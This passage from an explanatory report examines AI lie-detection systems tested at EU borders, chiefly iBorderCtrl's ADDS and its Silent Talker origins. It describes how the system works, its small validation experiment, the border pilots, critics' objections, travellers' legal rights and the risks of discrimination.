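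DHS had paid for much of the kiosk's development but, according to Privacy International, found it too slow for operational use. This was a serious drawback because the kiosk's makers had promoted it as a way to save officers' time. At Nogales the kiosk only had to be quick compared with an appointment of about 20 minutes. An officer at a busy passport desk takes less than 20 seconds to form a first impression, which is too short for a script of 17 questions. An agency could still use the kiosk for the smaller number of travellers it has already decided to question, or install enough kiosks for people to answer while they wait.

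A start-up called Discern Science International took over the attempt to sell AVATAR, and the technology news site Verdict, citing the Financial Times, reported that it was working to commercialise the system for borders and airports. Techzine's *Scientists make AI lie detector for airports*, which draws on the same newspaper, says the system films a traveller's reactions and analyses facial expressions, tone of voice and verbal responses. The signals it looks for include involuntary micro-expressions, which the stress of deceiving someone can cause.

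The emphasis on the face does not fit well with the earlier tests, because the Nogales software had used only the voice and the most useful signal in Canada had been where people looked. Micro-expressions are also rare, as Dinges and colleagues pointed out. A buyer could not assume that a result from one version of AVATAR applied to another, because each combination of sensors, questions and travellers would need its own test with people whose honesty the researchers could check.

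## How the iBorderCtrl lie detector worked and how it was tested, 2002 to 2018

iBorderCtrl took its lie detector from Silent Talker, a program from Manchester Metropolitan University that, like AVATAR, was later used with an on-screen border officer. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) traces the idea to Zuhair Bandar, a computer science lecturer. A marketing company had asked him for a handheld market research device with one button for consumers to press if they liked a product on a screen and another if they did not. Bandar wondered why they needed buttons when their faces already showed their reactions. He asked Janet Rothwell, a master's student, to stay on for a doctorate and design software that could read faces.

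Rothwell had a personal reason to be interested in lying. As a student in Leeds in 1980, she lived next door to the dormitory of the Yorkshire Ripper's last victim. The police had interviewed the serial killer nine times and let him go each time. Rothwell wondered whether a computer could have detected something odd in his behaviour.

### Silent Talker before the EU project

In the early 2000s Rothwell trained a neural network to follow facial movements such as blinking and blushing. She then gave it a few dozen clips of people answering the same questions honestly and dishonestly, to find what the liars had in common. *Intelligent lie-detector*, a Manchester Metropolitan University press release, describes one of the tests. One group of volunteers stole £10 from a box and then denied it, while a second group saw the money but left it alone. A hidden camera filmed both groups during questioning,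 and Silent Talker identified 80 percent of the liars. The press release gives no matching figure for the honest volunteers, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate from it.

The university nevertheless suggested that Silent Talker could be the most accurate lie detector yet and claimed that it was right in over 80 percent of cases. The Independent reported that the team compared this with 60 percent for the polygraph. Rothwell later told MIT Technology Review that the publicity had shocked her a little because she thought it came too early. The system stopped working if a person wore glasses, and all the interviews had the same lighting and concerned the same staged theft.

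Accounts of Silent Talker's accuracy vary widely. The main publication about the original system is a 2006 paper by Rothwell, Bandar and two colleagues, which reports a test on 39 subjects. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) cites it for classification rates of 74 to 87 percent, depending on the experimental condition, while *Borderline decisions* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) cites it for 63 to 70 percent. According to MIT Technology Review, accuracy never exceeded 80 percent while Rothwell was working on the system. But Manchester Metropolitan University's *Catching killers* (2014) gives a success rate of 90 percent, and Imperial College London's *Artificial intelligence lie detector developed by Imperial alumnus* gives 87 percent. Some of these figures may come from different tests.

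Rothwell left the university in 2006 and became an audiologist. Bandar formed a company with two of his students, James O'Shea and Keeley Crockett, and they looked for customers among police forces and private firms. They also adapted the software to detect whether people understood what they were hearing. In a 2012 study, they filmed 80 women in Tanzania who were learning about condoms and HIV. The software's estimates of who had understood the material predicted with 80 percent accuracy who would pass a short exam.

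The Tanzanian study led to the border project. In 2015 Athos Antoniades, who was helping to organise a bid for EU research money, emailed O'Shea to ask whether the Silent Talker team wanted to join. Growing road traffic had overwhelmed officers at the EU's land borders, and the EU was offering money for ways to make crossings faster and more secure.

### The consortium and the two-stage border check

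The project ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019, at first under the name iCROSS. An EU grant of €4,501,877.50 covered the whole budget, according to *iBorderCtrl* by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. iBorderCtrl's *Intelligent Portable Control System Project Presentation* lists the technology company European Dynamics Luxembourg as coordinator and 13 partners in nine countries. The partners included the Hungarian police, the Polish and Latvian border guards, a Greek railway operator, and universities in Manchester and Hanover. Stremble Ventures, a company in Cyprus, developed the avatar.

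The partners planned to save time mainly by moving part of the border check to the traveller's home. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a voluntary procedure in two stages. Travellers would first register online, enter details about themselves, their documents and their vehicle, and answer questions from an avatar. At the border, a guard with a portable unit would check this information against the person and the documents. The unit was supposed to work inside a bus or train as well as at a booth.

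*Avatar interviews and portable scanners to speed up border crossings* (Bilby, 2017) quotes Anastasia Garbi of European Dynamics as saying that the advantage of the first stage was that travellers could use an ordinary home computer instead of specialised scanners. They would upload pictures of their passport, visa and proof of funds, then face the avatar through a webcam. When they finished, the application would send them a QR code, which the guard would scan to retrieve everything they had submitted.

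The lie detector was one of several modules. At the crossing, others would check whether documents were genuine and compare the traveller's face, fingerprints and palm veins with stored data. Another could collect Twitter data from travellers who consented. The Risk Based Assessment Tool would combine the results into a risk score for the guard, who would give low-risk travellers a short check and examine the others more thoroughly. Another program would search the collected data for patterns that could improve later risk assessments.

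A deceptive interview was therefore supposed to raise a traveller's risk score without deciding the case. The size of that increase is important, but officials had blacked out the proposed risk indicators and thresholds in the project documents that AlgorithmWatch discusses. The final summary in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* acknowledges that the modules also differed in maturity. Fingerprint readers were already ordinary border equipment, while ADDS was a prototype that its developers still had to train.

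According to CORDIS, the original plan also included lie detection at the border itself, where software would analyse travellers in real time while an officer questioned them. The published tests of ADDS covered only the avatar interview.

### From video to a verdict

ADDS analyses how travellers move their faces and heads while they answer, and ignores what they say. It also differs from AVATAR, which compares each person with their own baseline. ADDS applies a pattern learned from other people to every new face. O'Shea and colleagues describe five steps between the webcam and the score:

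1. Object locators find the head and each eye in a frame of the video. A typical locator is a neural network that the team has trained on earlier recordings.
2. Pattern detectors determine the state of each object. For the left eye, one detector gives a 1 if the eye is closed and a 0 if it is not, and another does the same for "half closed". If both give 0, the eye is open.
3. Channel coders follow these states over a series of frames. A change from open to half open is one microgesture. If a change from half open to closed comes next, the two together may be a blink or a wink.
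4. Group channel coders summarise all the channels over the same period as one list of 38 numbers, called a vector.
5. The deception classifier, another neural network, converts the vector into a score between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive.

The 38 channels cover the eyes, the face, face angle and "other" data. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik give the examples of left-eye blinks, increasing facial redness and the direction of head movements. They also report that one of the 38 channels was the person's gender.

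The webcam recorded 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels, and each vector of 38 numbers summarised a one-second slot. A slot was valid only if it contained data for the face and both eyes. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that the public documents do not explain exactly how the program reduced 30 frames to one vector.

The slots almost certainly overlapped. O'Shea and colleagues extracted 86,586 vectors from 448 video clips, about 193 per clip. If each vector had come from a separate second, the average clip would have lasted more than three minutes, which is a long time for a question such as "What is your first name?" If the window moved forward by one frame at a time, 193 slots would fit into about seven and a half seconds. Neighbouring vectors would then share 29 of their 30 frames and be nearly identical.

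To score an answer, ADDS averages the scores of its valid slots:

D<sub>q</sub> = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n

D<sub>q</sub> is the deception score for question q, each d is the score of one slot, and n is the number of valid slots. ADDS labels the answer truthful if the average is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it is +0.05 or higher, and "unknown" if it is in between or there are no valid slots.

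Suppose a traveller's answer has six valid slots, with scores of +0.62, −0.10, +0.35, −0.48, +0.21 and −0.12. The average is +0.08, so ADDS labels the answer deceptive. If the last slot had scored −0.42, the average would have been +0.03 and ADDS would have labelled the answer unknown. If it had scored −0.90, the average would have been −0.05 and the label truthful. In an answer with 193 slots, a single slot would have much less influence.

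The score of +0.08 is a position on the network's own scale, not an 8 percent probability of a lie. The team chose the cut-offs by hand from their experimental data. The "unknown" band covers only a twentieth of the scale, so an average slightly above zero is enough for a verdict of deception. The rule does not adjust for the number of valid slots in the average, so an answer with one can receive the same verdict as an answer with hundreds.

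ADDS scores each question and the interview as a whole. In the finished system, the scores would also affect the interview in progress. Crockett's 2018 lecture *Adapted Psychological Profiling Verses the Right to an Explainable Decision* lists neutral, sceptical and positive versions of the avatar. If ADDS scored one answer as deceptive, the avatar could ask the next question more sceptically. An honest traveller misjudged by the system would then face a sceptical avatar and might become agitated. The developers planned to study how the avatar's behaviour affected the results, but their 2018 experiment used a neutral avatar throughout.

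### The argument for microgestures

Silent Talker's developers agreed with psychologists who say that no single movement reveals a lie, so they built the system to look for combinations. A particular sequence of eye, head and face movements might occur more often when people lie, even if one of them, such as an averted gaze, means nothing by itself.

Suppose, as an invented example, that liars and truth tellers blink equally often and turn their heads equally often, but liars tend to do both at the same moment. Counting blinks or head turns separately would not distinguish the groups, but a program that examined the two together could in principle do so. With about 40 channels, there are far more combinations than a human observer could follow.

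The developers also distinguish a microgesture from a micro-expression. A detector that relies on micro-expressions depends on a theory about which emotions liars feel and how faces show them. A microgesture, such as an eye going from open to half open, has no assigned meaning. O'Shea and colleagues argue that the network learns which interactions between movements accompany lying, so it does not matter whether a psychologist is right about any particular gesture. They thought most research on micro-expressions was closer to testing whether someone recognises concealed information than to detecting lies, and did not consider it good evidence for use at borders.

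O'Shea put the argument more bluntly to MIT Technology Review: "we don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one." This is partly right. A program can make accurate predictions even if no one can explain why they work, and evidence against Ekman's account of micro-expressions would not by itself show that a program using other movements fails. But the pattern the program learned must still hold for people who were not in its training data.

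The system also relied more on psychology than O'Shea's remark suggests. O'Shea told the magazine that the channels were chosen from academic literature on deception. In the 2018 paper, he and his colleagues assumed that stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control and "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone, affect how a liar moves. Minkin and Brandner point out that the 2006 paper used the word "microexpression" and took its definition from Ekman. The later distinction still describes a real difference in method, because the program can produce a score without first identifying an emotion.

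Silent Talker's verdicts are hard to explain because a neural network chooses which patterns to treat as signs of deception. Crockett called the system "a collection of black box technologies" and described an attempt to replace its final network with a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of simple comparisons. The tree matched the network's accuracy of 96.8 percent, in a test where the same people could appear in both the training and test data. But it had thousands of decision points, and one of its rules for identifying deception had twelve numerical conditions. Crockett concluded that no human could learn to apply the tree. A border guard could in theory print the rule that flagged a traveller, but it would do little to help either of them understand the verdict.

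### The suitcase experiment

The ADDS team needed recordings of people answering border questions, some truthfully and some not. They recruited 32 volunteers and assigned 17 to deceive and 15 to tell the truth. The abstract of the 2018 paper gives the number of volunteers as 30.

| | Deceptive | Truthful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Women | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| White European | 13 | 9 | 22 |
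| Asian or Arabic | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 32 |

Every volunteer packed a suitcase with trousers, a T-shirt, shower gel, toothpaste, a hand towel and a boxed bottle of perfume. The truthful volunteers kept their own identities and answered questions about a real friend or relative. The deceptive volunteers received a false identity, a short life history and a description of an invented relative in the EU. An assistant then put a prohibited item in each deceptive volunteer's perfume box.

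The prohibited item depended on which of four scenarios the volunteer was in, and the team meant the scenarios to differ in emotional intensity. In the most intense, the item was a test tube representing an infectious biohazard, and the volunteer also watched a video about turning such material into a weapon. The second used the test tube without the video. The third used a clear packet of soap powder as pretend drugs, and the mildest used a forbidden agricultural or food product, such as seeds. O'Shea and colleagues did not report separate results for the scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether higher stakes made the lies easier to detect. Such a comparison would have been of little value with only 17 people divided among four scenarios.

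Each volunteer then sat in front of a screen showing a neutral still picture of a male officer in uniform, while a synthetic voice asked the questions. A researcher secretly controlled the interview over Wi-Fi, playing each question, repeating it if necessary and clicking to continue when the volunteer had finished answering. Computer scientists call this a "Wizard of Oz" experiment because the participant seems to be dealing with a machine that a hidden person operates. The recording for each question began when the voice started to speak, so the clips also included the volunteer listening.

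The interview had 13 questions. Five asked for the volunteer's family name, first name, date of birth, place of birth and citizenship. Another five asked what was in the suitcase, how many items it held, whether any were prohibited, whether the volunteer had seen posters of prohibited items, and whether opening the case would confirm the answers. The last three asked who could confirm the volunteer's identity, how the two were related, and where that person lived. The team started with questions from border guards and railway staff, but many were impractical in a laboratory, so the team wrote substitutes that it believed made similar mental demands.

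Some of the differences between the groups had little to do with lying itself. The truthful volunteers could give their birthdays automatically, while the deceptive ones had to recall a biography they had just learned, which a smuggler travelling under his own name would not have to do. The deceptive volunteers also lied because researchers had told them to, a common weakness of laboratory studies of lying.

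After the interview, the volunteers rated how they had felt, including how guilty. The interview had only 13 questions, but the researchers had 448 clips, or 14 per person, and did not explain the difference. The clips yielded 43,051 truthful vectors and 43,535 deceptive ones.

### Results with familiar and unfamiliar people

In the first of two tests of the classifier, O'Shea and colleagues mixed the vectors from all the volunteers and used 70 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They repeated this in ten rounds, a method called tenfold cross-validation. They also tried networks with between 11 and 20 artificial neurons in the middle layer. The smallest network was about 94 percent accurate in the test, and the largest correctly classified 96.55 percent of truthful vectors and 96.78 percent of deceptive ones.

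Every volunteer in this test also appeared in the training data, so the network could score well by recognising faces. Overlapping slots would have made this easier, because a test vector could have near copies in the training data. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had expected high results because the network had learned some of the characteristics of the people it was classifying.

For the second test, the researchers removed one truthful and one deceptive volunteer from the data, trained the network on the other 30, and tested it on the pair. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs.

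| Test | Truthful person | Accuracy | Deceptive person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, European | 100% | Man, Asian or Arabic | 57% |
| 2 | Man, Asian or Arabic | 50% | Woman, European | 36% |
| 3 | Man, Asian or Arabic | 50% | Woman, European | 100% |
| 4 | Man, European | 90% | Woman, European | 100% |
| 5 | Man, Asian or Arabic | 100% | Man, European | 10% |
| 6 | Man, European | 72% | Man, European | 100% |
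| 7 | Man, Asian or Arabic | 100% | Woman, European | 100% |
| 8 | Woman, European | 38% | Woman, Asian or Arabic | 100% |
| 9 | Man, European | 80% | Man, European | 60% |
| Mean | | 75.55% | | 73.66% |

Average accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 75 percent, when the system was tested on people it had not been trained on. That was still well above the 54 percent that Bond and DePaulo found for human judges, though the judges in their review faced many different kinds of lies and had no training on the task.

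ADDS's scores also varied widely from person to person, so a traveller could not infer from the average how the system would perform on them. It scored 100 percent for eight of the 18 people, but 10 percent for the deceptive man in the fifth test and 38 percent for the truthful woman in the eighth.

O'Shea and colleagues did not state whether the percentages refer to answers or to one-second slots, though the frequent scores of exactly 50 or 100 percent suggest a small number of answers rather than thousands of slots. They also did not state how they counted "unknown" answers, so the false positive rate for truthful people cannot be calculated exactly. It would be about 24 percent if ADDS had classified as deceptive every answer it did not classify as truthful.

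The team wanted to know whether a machine interview could bring out behaviour that lets an automatic system detect deception at a rate statistically above chance. They considered the results promising and thought they suggested that it could, but reported no significance test for the nine pairs. A rough calculation from their table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for accuracy of 57 to 94 percent on truthful people and 47 to 100 percent on deceptive people. The second interval includes 50 percent, so the test on deceptive people alone does not rule out guessing. No group answered the same questions from a human officer, so the experiment could not show whether the avatar brought out more or fewer signs of lying than a guard would.

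### The limits the developers named

O'Shea and colleagues wrote that they had too little training data. They had removed only duplicate vectors from the data and had not tuned the network. They expected it to be more accurate on new people if it were trained on a larger group that varied more in age, gender and ethnicity. This was a reasonable hypothesis, but the 2018 experiment did not test it. Members of the team later recorded 100 volunteers in a similar suitcase role-play, according to Communications of the ACM.

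They also warned that the uneven make-up of the groups might have influenced the classifier. Their table shows that seven of the ten women in the experiment were deceptive, compared with ten of the 22 men. Gender was one of the network's inputs, so it could have learned to treat being a woman as a sign of lying.

The results on new people fit this explanation. Deceptive women averaged 87 percent accuracy and deceptive men 57 percent. Truthful men averaged 80 percent, while the only truthful woman scored 38 percent. Labelling every woman deceptive and every man truthful would have been right for 13 of these 18 people, or 72 percent, close to what ADDS achieved. The sample is too small to show that the network used such a rule, and chance could have produced the same pattern. The table shows no similar pattern for ethnicity, but only two of the nine deceptive test subjects were Asian or Arabic.

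The developers planned to collect data from a more diverse population and improve the network. They also planned to readjust the thresholds by hand after the first runs of the border pilot.

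## The border pilots and the people who were screened, 2018 to 2019

iBorderCtrl became international news in the autumn of 2018, when the European Commission publicised the coming border pilots. CNN picked up the story around the start of November, and newspapers and technology sites in Europe and the United States followed within days. *AI Lie Detector?* (Meyer, 2018), an article in Fortune, reported that the trials would begin in a laboratory setting, so that border guards could get used to the system, and then move to "realistic conditions along the borders".

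Some early coverage was inaccurate. Several reports, including Fortune's, placed the tests at airports, but the project designed its equipment for land borders, and CORDIS lists roads, walkways and train stations. Journalists also reported that the developers had tested the lie detector on 34 people with 76 percent accuracy, which they hoped to raise to 85 percent. The 2018 paper lists 32 volunteers, and the 76 percent applied only to truthful people.

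### The objections and the project's answers

Bruno Verschuere, a professor of forensic psychology at the University of Amsterdam, told the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that micro-expressions are poor indicators of lying. Courthouse News' *EU Tests AI Lie Detection at Border Crossings* quotes him as saying of the project, "This is the embodiment of everything that can go wrong with lie detection." According to The Independent, Bennett Kleinberg, a researcher at the University of London, said the idea was controversial and had little evidence behind it.

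Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation at the University of Derby who had helped British police with interview techniques, called the project "not credible" in The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. He said there was no evidence that watching for microgestures accurately measures lying. The developers could answer Verschuere by pointing out that ADDS does not look for micro-expressions, but that would not answer Bull, who was talking about microgestures.

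Andrew McStay, who wrote a book on emotional AI, rejected the word "pseudoscience" in Warin (2019), *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe*. He did not think the whole field was fundamentally flawed, but he objected to using the technology at borders, where people are under strain, and called it "deeply controversial" to judge from a single camera whether they are lying. Lina Dencik, who had studied the project with Sánchez-Monedero, thought that arguing about accuracy was a distraction. She wanted to know why governments were treating new technical systems as the solution to social and political problems.

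Politicians and campaigners also objected. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament, was among the critics, and two members of the Dutch parliament from her party, D66, sent their government questions on 7 November 2018. They asked whether a test on 34 people was enough to justify a pilot in three countries, where the system would wrongly profile many travellers. The justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, answered that he did not know the pilot's specific conditions, that it had to comply with the EU's border code and data protection law, and that it was too early to call the project a success (Tweede Kamer, 2018). The Netherlands had no interest in joining it.

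In Greece, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis filed a petition in parliament on 5 November 2018. According to EDRi, a European network of such groups, the responsible minister had 25 days to reply. Eleftherios Chelioudakis, a co-founder of Homo Digitalis, asked what problem the technology was supposed to solve. He did not expect it to spread in Europe, because he thought the courts would find it unlawful. But he feared that countries with weaker protections would adopt it.

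George Boultadakis of European Dynamics, one of the project's coordinators, told Courthouse News that the system was safe because it relied on "the correlated risks from various analyses" and not on the interview alone. This defence is reasonable if the interview counted for little in the final score, but outsiders could not check that because the risk thresholds were blacked out.

The project also addressed the scientific dispute in a statement on its website, which The Next Web's *The EU's border control 'lie detector' AI is hogwash* (2018) reproduces. The project said it was "well aware about the controversy" and presented ADDS as research into the open question of whether non-verbal signs of deception exist, with experiments to support or refute the hypothesis.

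The developers said that an ethics adviser was involved, that the pilot did not replace normal checks, and that ADDS was not an authorised law enforcement tool. Using it in real border checks would require a legal basis, which they said did not exist in EU law at the time.

### Who took part in the pilots

Warin writes that the pilots took place on the borders between Hungary and Serbia, Latvia and Russia, and Greece and North Macedonia. He writes that for nine months, travellers there could choose to be interviewed by an avatar before crossing. The Independent had earlier reported plans for a trial at four crossing points, led by the Hungarian police.

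According to CPO Magazine, the project also invited travellers to take part in the pilots on its own website, and stressed that they had no obligation to do so. It explained that ADDS was still in development, so guards could not use it for actual border checks, but that the project needed pilots at selected crossings to simulate real conditions.

The project's final summary on CORDIS focuses on the guards. It describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries and two phases. Hungarian, Latvian and Greek officers evaluated the complete system and its parts at the beginning and end. According to the summary, the pilots validated the basic concept and produced promising results for individual modules. It does not give the number of participants or an error rate, or specify whether ADDS was one of the promising modules.

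In March 2020 the Commission gave a different account. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, told the European Parliament in a written answer that, according to the project, the trials had involved "only staff members of the project" (European Commission, *Parliamentary question*, 2020). She added that iBorderCtrl was a research project, with no plan to pilot or deploy a working system.

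These accounts are hard to reconcile. Johansson was repeating what the project had told the Commission, but a reporter from outside the project had already taken the interview and received a result. Her statement could still be true of the formal trials if the project regarded the reporter's interview as a demonstration. Warin names no traveller who accepted the offer and gives no total. There is no public evidence of how many other outsiders went through the system, or whether any of them were ordinary travellers.

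Who was screened affects what the pilots could have shown. Project staff could have followed scripts with assigned lies, so the researchers would have known who was lying. But staff know how the system works and have no reason to fear being refused entry, so their results would reveal little about real travellers at a Serbian crossing. Testing ordinary travellers would have been more realistic, but without independent checks the researchers could not have counted the errors.

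More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not obtain the documents describing the pilots' scenarios and results. Minkin and Brandner point out that it is therefore unclear whether the pilots showed any bias.

A Commission spokesman also played down the purpose of the work, telling the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that nobody had expected iBorderCtrl to deliver ready-made products. But according to one of the project documents that AlgorithmWatch did obtain, industry was the main developer, the objective was to put real products on the market one day, and each part had been built for quick deployment once the EU funding ended.

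### The Intercept's test

The only detailed public account of an individual result comes from The Intercept. In 2019 one of its reporters took the avatar interview before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She said she answered all 16 questions honestly, but ADDS classified four of her answers as false and gave her an overall score of 48 out of 100.

A Hungarian policeman who assessed the result told her that it called for further checks, but officers did not carry them out. She did not see the result at the border. The Intercept obtained a copy only after filing a data access request under European privacy law.

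The score of 48 is difficult to interpret. It was not simply a share of the answers, since four out of 16 is 25 percent and the 12 that ADDS accepted make 75 percent. The press reports also do not make clear whether a high score counts against the traveller. Warin describes the number as the likelihood that the traveller is being deceitful, while The Intercept describes it more loosely as showing the guard whether the machine judged the traveller truthful.

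The interview shows that an honest traveller could fail a quarter of the questions without noticing anything unusual, and that a police officer would be the first to learn of it. One interview cannot establish how often the system is wrong.

The officer may have let the reporter go because he judged the result unconvincing, which is what the designers hoped a human would do. But the project also said that guards could not use the system for actual checks. If he let her go for that reason, her experience gives little indication of how officers would behave if they could act on the score.

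### What happens to a flagged traveller

After the interview at home, the traveller receives the QR code but normally not the result of the lie detector. At the crossing, the guard checks the traveller's documents and biometrics, and the software uses the results to recalculate the traveller's risk. In The Intercept's account, the guard's tablet shows the lie detector's score out of 100. If ADDS has classified answers as false, it places the traveller in a "medium risk" or "high risk" category, depending on how many. The guard then decides how thoroughly to examine the traveller.

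Early newspaper reports described a simpler system. According to The Independent, travellers who passed would receive a QR code that let them through, and only those ADDS judged to be lying would meet a human official. But in the procedure the reporter went through, and in the project's technical documents, everyone who finished the registration received a code and a guard handled every crossing.

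A thorough check is usually an inconvenience, but it can lead to a passenger being refused entry and held. In a study of five international airports, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2014) reported that border guards admit most passengers from outside the EU, some after extended checks, and may refer others to protection services. They refuse a small number after examining the entry requirements in detail. They may hold these passengers in the transit area or a special facility until the guards have verified all the issues, the refusal is final and a return flight is available.

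The study covered ordinary checks by officers before iBorderCtrl began, but it gives an idea of what could happen if more people were sent to a detailed check. Most honest people would get through, but later than planned. Missing a bus or spending a night in a transit zone is a real burden for someone who has done nothing wrong. A longer examination also gives officers more chances to find a problem with a hotel booking or proof of funds that they would otherwise have overlooked.

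#### Whether the guard corrects the machine

The project relied on the guard to catch the software's mistakes. Hall and Clapton (2021), in *Programming the machine*, point out that the project's technical framework said guards would use their own experience in making the final decision, but one of the project's stated objectives was to reduce the "subjective control" of human agents and increase "objective control" by automated means. Guards who believe the software is more objective than they are have little reason to overrule it.

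Minkin and Brandner also warn that the perceived authority of an automated result can lead an expert to a wrong decision. No one has published data on how often guards in the pilots followed or rejected a score, so the strength of this effect at a border is unknown. A guard would have few grounds for disagreeing with ADDS, because the tablet shows the score but not the movements that produced it.

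### What travellers can refuse, see and contest

Travellers in the pilots could decline the interview and go through the ordinary border check. The project did not claim that participation would always be voluntary, since regular use would need a law that could make the interview compulsory. Even an optional interview puts some pressure on people. The Next Web asked why anyone with nothing to hide would decline a lie detector, and a guard might ask the same about a traveller who chose the slower queue.

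A traveller who agrees to be screened has a right to see the personal data that the authorities hold, as The Intercept's reporter did. This right is much less useful to a traveller at a crossing than to a journalist investigating the system, because an access request takes weeks and the guard decides within minutes. Most people also would not think to ask unless they suspected that the lie detector had affected their treatment.

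Travellers can get a copy of their score more easily than an explanation of it. A traveller might learn that ADDS had classified her answer about the purpose of her trip as deceptive. But she could not get a reason she could understand from either the neural network or Crockett's decision tree, so she would have nothing specific to rebut.

*EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), an article on the project's aftermath, states that the EU Law Enforcement Directive prohibits automated decision-making, so a border guard must verify the assessment. The prohibition covers decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. If a guard glances at the score and then follows it, a human has formally made the decision, and the traveller may lose the rule's protection even though the score in practice determined the outcome.

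Travellers have firmer rights when an officer refuses them entry. The Schengen Borders Code (*Regulation (EU) 2016/399 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires border guards to respect human dignity, especially with vulnerable people, and to keep their measures proportionate. Officers who send someone from outside the EU to a thorough second check must explain its purpose and procedure. If they refuse entry, they must give the precise reasons on a standard form. The traveller can appeal, but the appeal does not suspend the refusal.

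These rules protect a traveller better against an arbitrary refusal than against a bad score. The standard form lists reasons such as a false document, a missing visa, insufficient money or no proof of the purpose of the stay, but not a score indicating deception. If ADDS made a guard suspicious, and the guard then decided that a traveller had not justified her visit, the form would give only the unjustified visit as the reason. She could appeal against that reason without ever learning that ADDS had prompted the suspicion. The Intercept reported that in most cases travellers would never know whether the avatar test had contributed to a refusal.

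The published accounts of the pilots describe no procedure for challenging the score itself. If ADDS wrongly scored a traveller's answer about her surname as deceptive, she could at least show her passport, but she would have no comparable proof of her plans for the following week.

### Does voluntary participation rule out discrimination?

The project acknowledged on its website that lie detection would affect travellers' fundamental rights. But it argued that the test was voluntary and that "issues with respect to discrimination, human dignity, etc. therefore cannot occur." Giovanni Buttarelli, who headed the EU's data protection authority, told The Intercept that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. He asked whether it evaluated only possible lies or also features such as skin colour and eye shape.

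Consent determines who takes the test but has no effect on how accurate it is for them. Suppose that 100 honest volunteers from each of two ethnic groups take the interview, and the system wrongly flags 10 people in the first group and 30 in the second. The second group faces three times as many unjustified checks, even though all 200 people agreed to take part.

Consent would be more meaningful if travellers knew about any difference in error rates between groups before they agreed. Travellers in the pilots could not have known, because the developers had no reliable error rates for different groups. In its March 2020 answer, the European Commission said that detailed results were not yet available and gave no error rates.

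A better argument for the project's position is that people who dislike the idea can stay away, and a biased score cannot cause an unjustified search or a refusal if it has no influence on the border check. The pilots may have met this condition, but it protects people only as long as officers ignore the result. Even in a pilot, a wrong result leaves a police record suggesting that a person lied, which may be an affront to dignity whether or not anybody acts on it.

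Voluntary use could also lead to unequal treatment. The project promised a faster crossing to travellers who registered in advance. If members of one group have reason to expect the software to misread them, they may choose the slower queue, and the faster service would then go mainly to people whose faces the system handles well.

### Who the system may misread

There is very little measured evidence about how ADDS treats different groups. The 2018 test with unfamiliar people suggested that ADDS might misjudge honest women, but it included only one honest woman. The sample was also too small to support conclusions about ethnicity.

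Minkin and Brandner cite a 2018 study that found racial bias in emotion recognition systems, and Hall and Clapton cite several studies that found facial recognition misidentified women, young people and people of colour at high rates. ADDS recognises neither emotions nor faces, so these findings do not apply to it. The facial recognition studies are still relevant to the wider iBorderCtrl system, which also matched faces and fed the result into the same risk score.

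For most other groups, the danger is plausible but untested. Honest people can also feel the stress that the developers expected in liars. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, warned in CPO Magazine that such a "suspicion-generator" could become a nightmare for nervous or tired people. The National Research Council had raised the same concern about the polygraph.

Disabled and neurodivergent travellers may have a more specific problem. Facial paralysis, a drooping eyelid, tics, a tremor or a skin condition can alter the movements and skin colour that ADDS measures, and some autistic people avoid looking at a face on a screen. The network might classify such movements as deceptive if they resembled those of the deceptive volunteers, but it might also classify them as truthful, or fail to find both eyes and return "unknown". O'Shea and colleagues did not report results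 for disabled or neurodivergent people, so nobody can tell which would happen.

Hall and Clapton focus on transgender travellers, survivors of trauma and people seeking asylum. They apply research on airport body scanners, asylum interviews and facial analysis to iBorderCtrl. They did not test the system, and their stronger claims, such as that it is "highly likely" to reproduce racial bias, are predictions.

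Critics object to software that treats gender as a fixed choice between male and female, because it can misclassify transgender travellers. Security staff have already treated transgender people as deceptive when their appearance did not match what the staff expected. The objection applies to ADDS, which used gender as one of its 38 channels. It is not known how often, if ever, a wrong entry in that channel would change a verdict.

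Hall and Clapton cite research showing that survivors of torture or sexual violence have high rates of shame and dissociation, a state in which people feel detached from what is happening to them. A survivor may avoid a subject, remember it incompletely or speak about it without visible emotion. Human officials already misjudge such behaviour, and a program trained on volunteers talking about the contents of a suitcase would have had no examples of this behaviour.

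Some asylum seekers have also had to lie to stay alive. Hall and Clapton give the example of a gay man or lesbian who has hidden their sexuality from a hostile government for years and must now disclose it to an official. The project did not intend ADDS to decide asylum claims, but Hall and Clapton worry that officials might later use a "deceptive" result from the border as evidence that an asylum applicant is not credible. There is no known case of this, but credibility often decides such claims, so a wrong result used this way would do far more harm than a delay at the crossing.

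A larger and more varied set of recordings could reduce some of these risks, as the developers hoped, but might not remove them. Minkin and Brandner warn that training the system mainly on data from non-EU citizens could lead it to associate non-European faces with deception. The developers would need truthful and deceptive examples from each group, and it is hard to imagine an ethical way to collect them from survivors of torture.

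### Nicholas George at Philadelphia airport

The pilots left so little public evidence that the best documented harm connected with behaviour screening comes from human officers in the United States. In August 2009 Nicholas George, a student at Pomona College in California, was about to fly from Philadelphia to start his final year. Security staff asked him to empty his pockets and found English-Arabic flashcards for his language course, some with words such as "bomb" and "terrorist". He was also carrying a book critical of US foreign policy.

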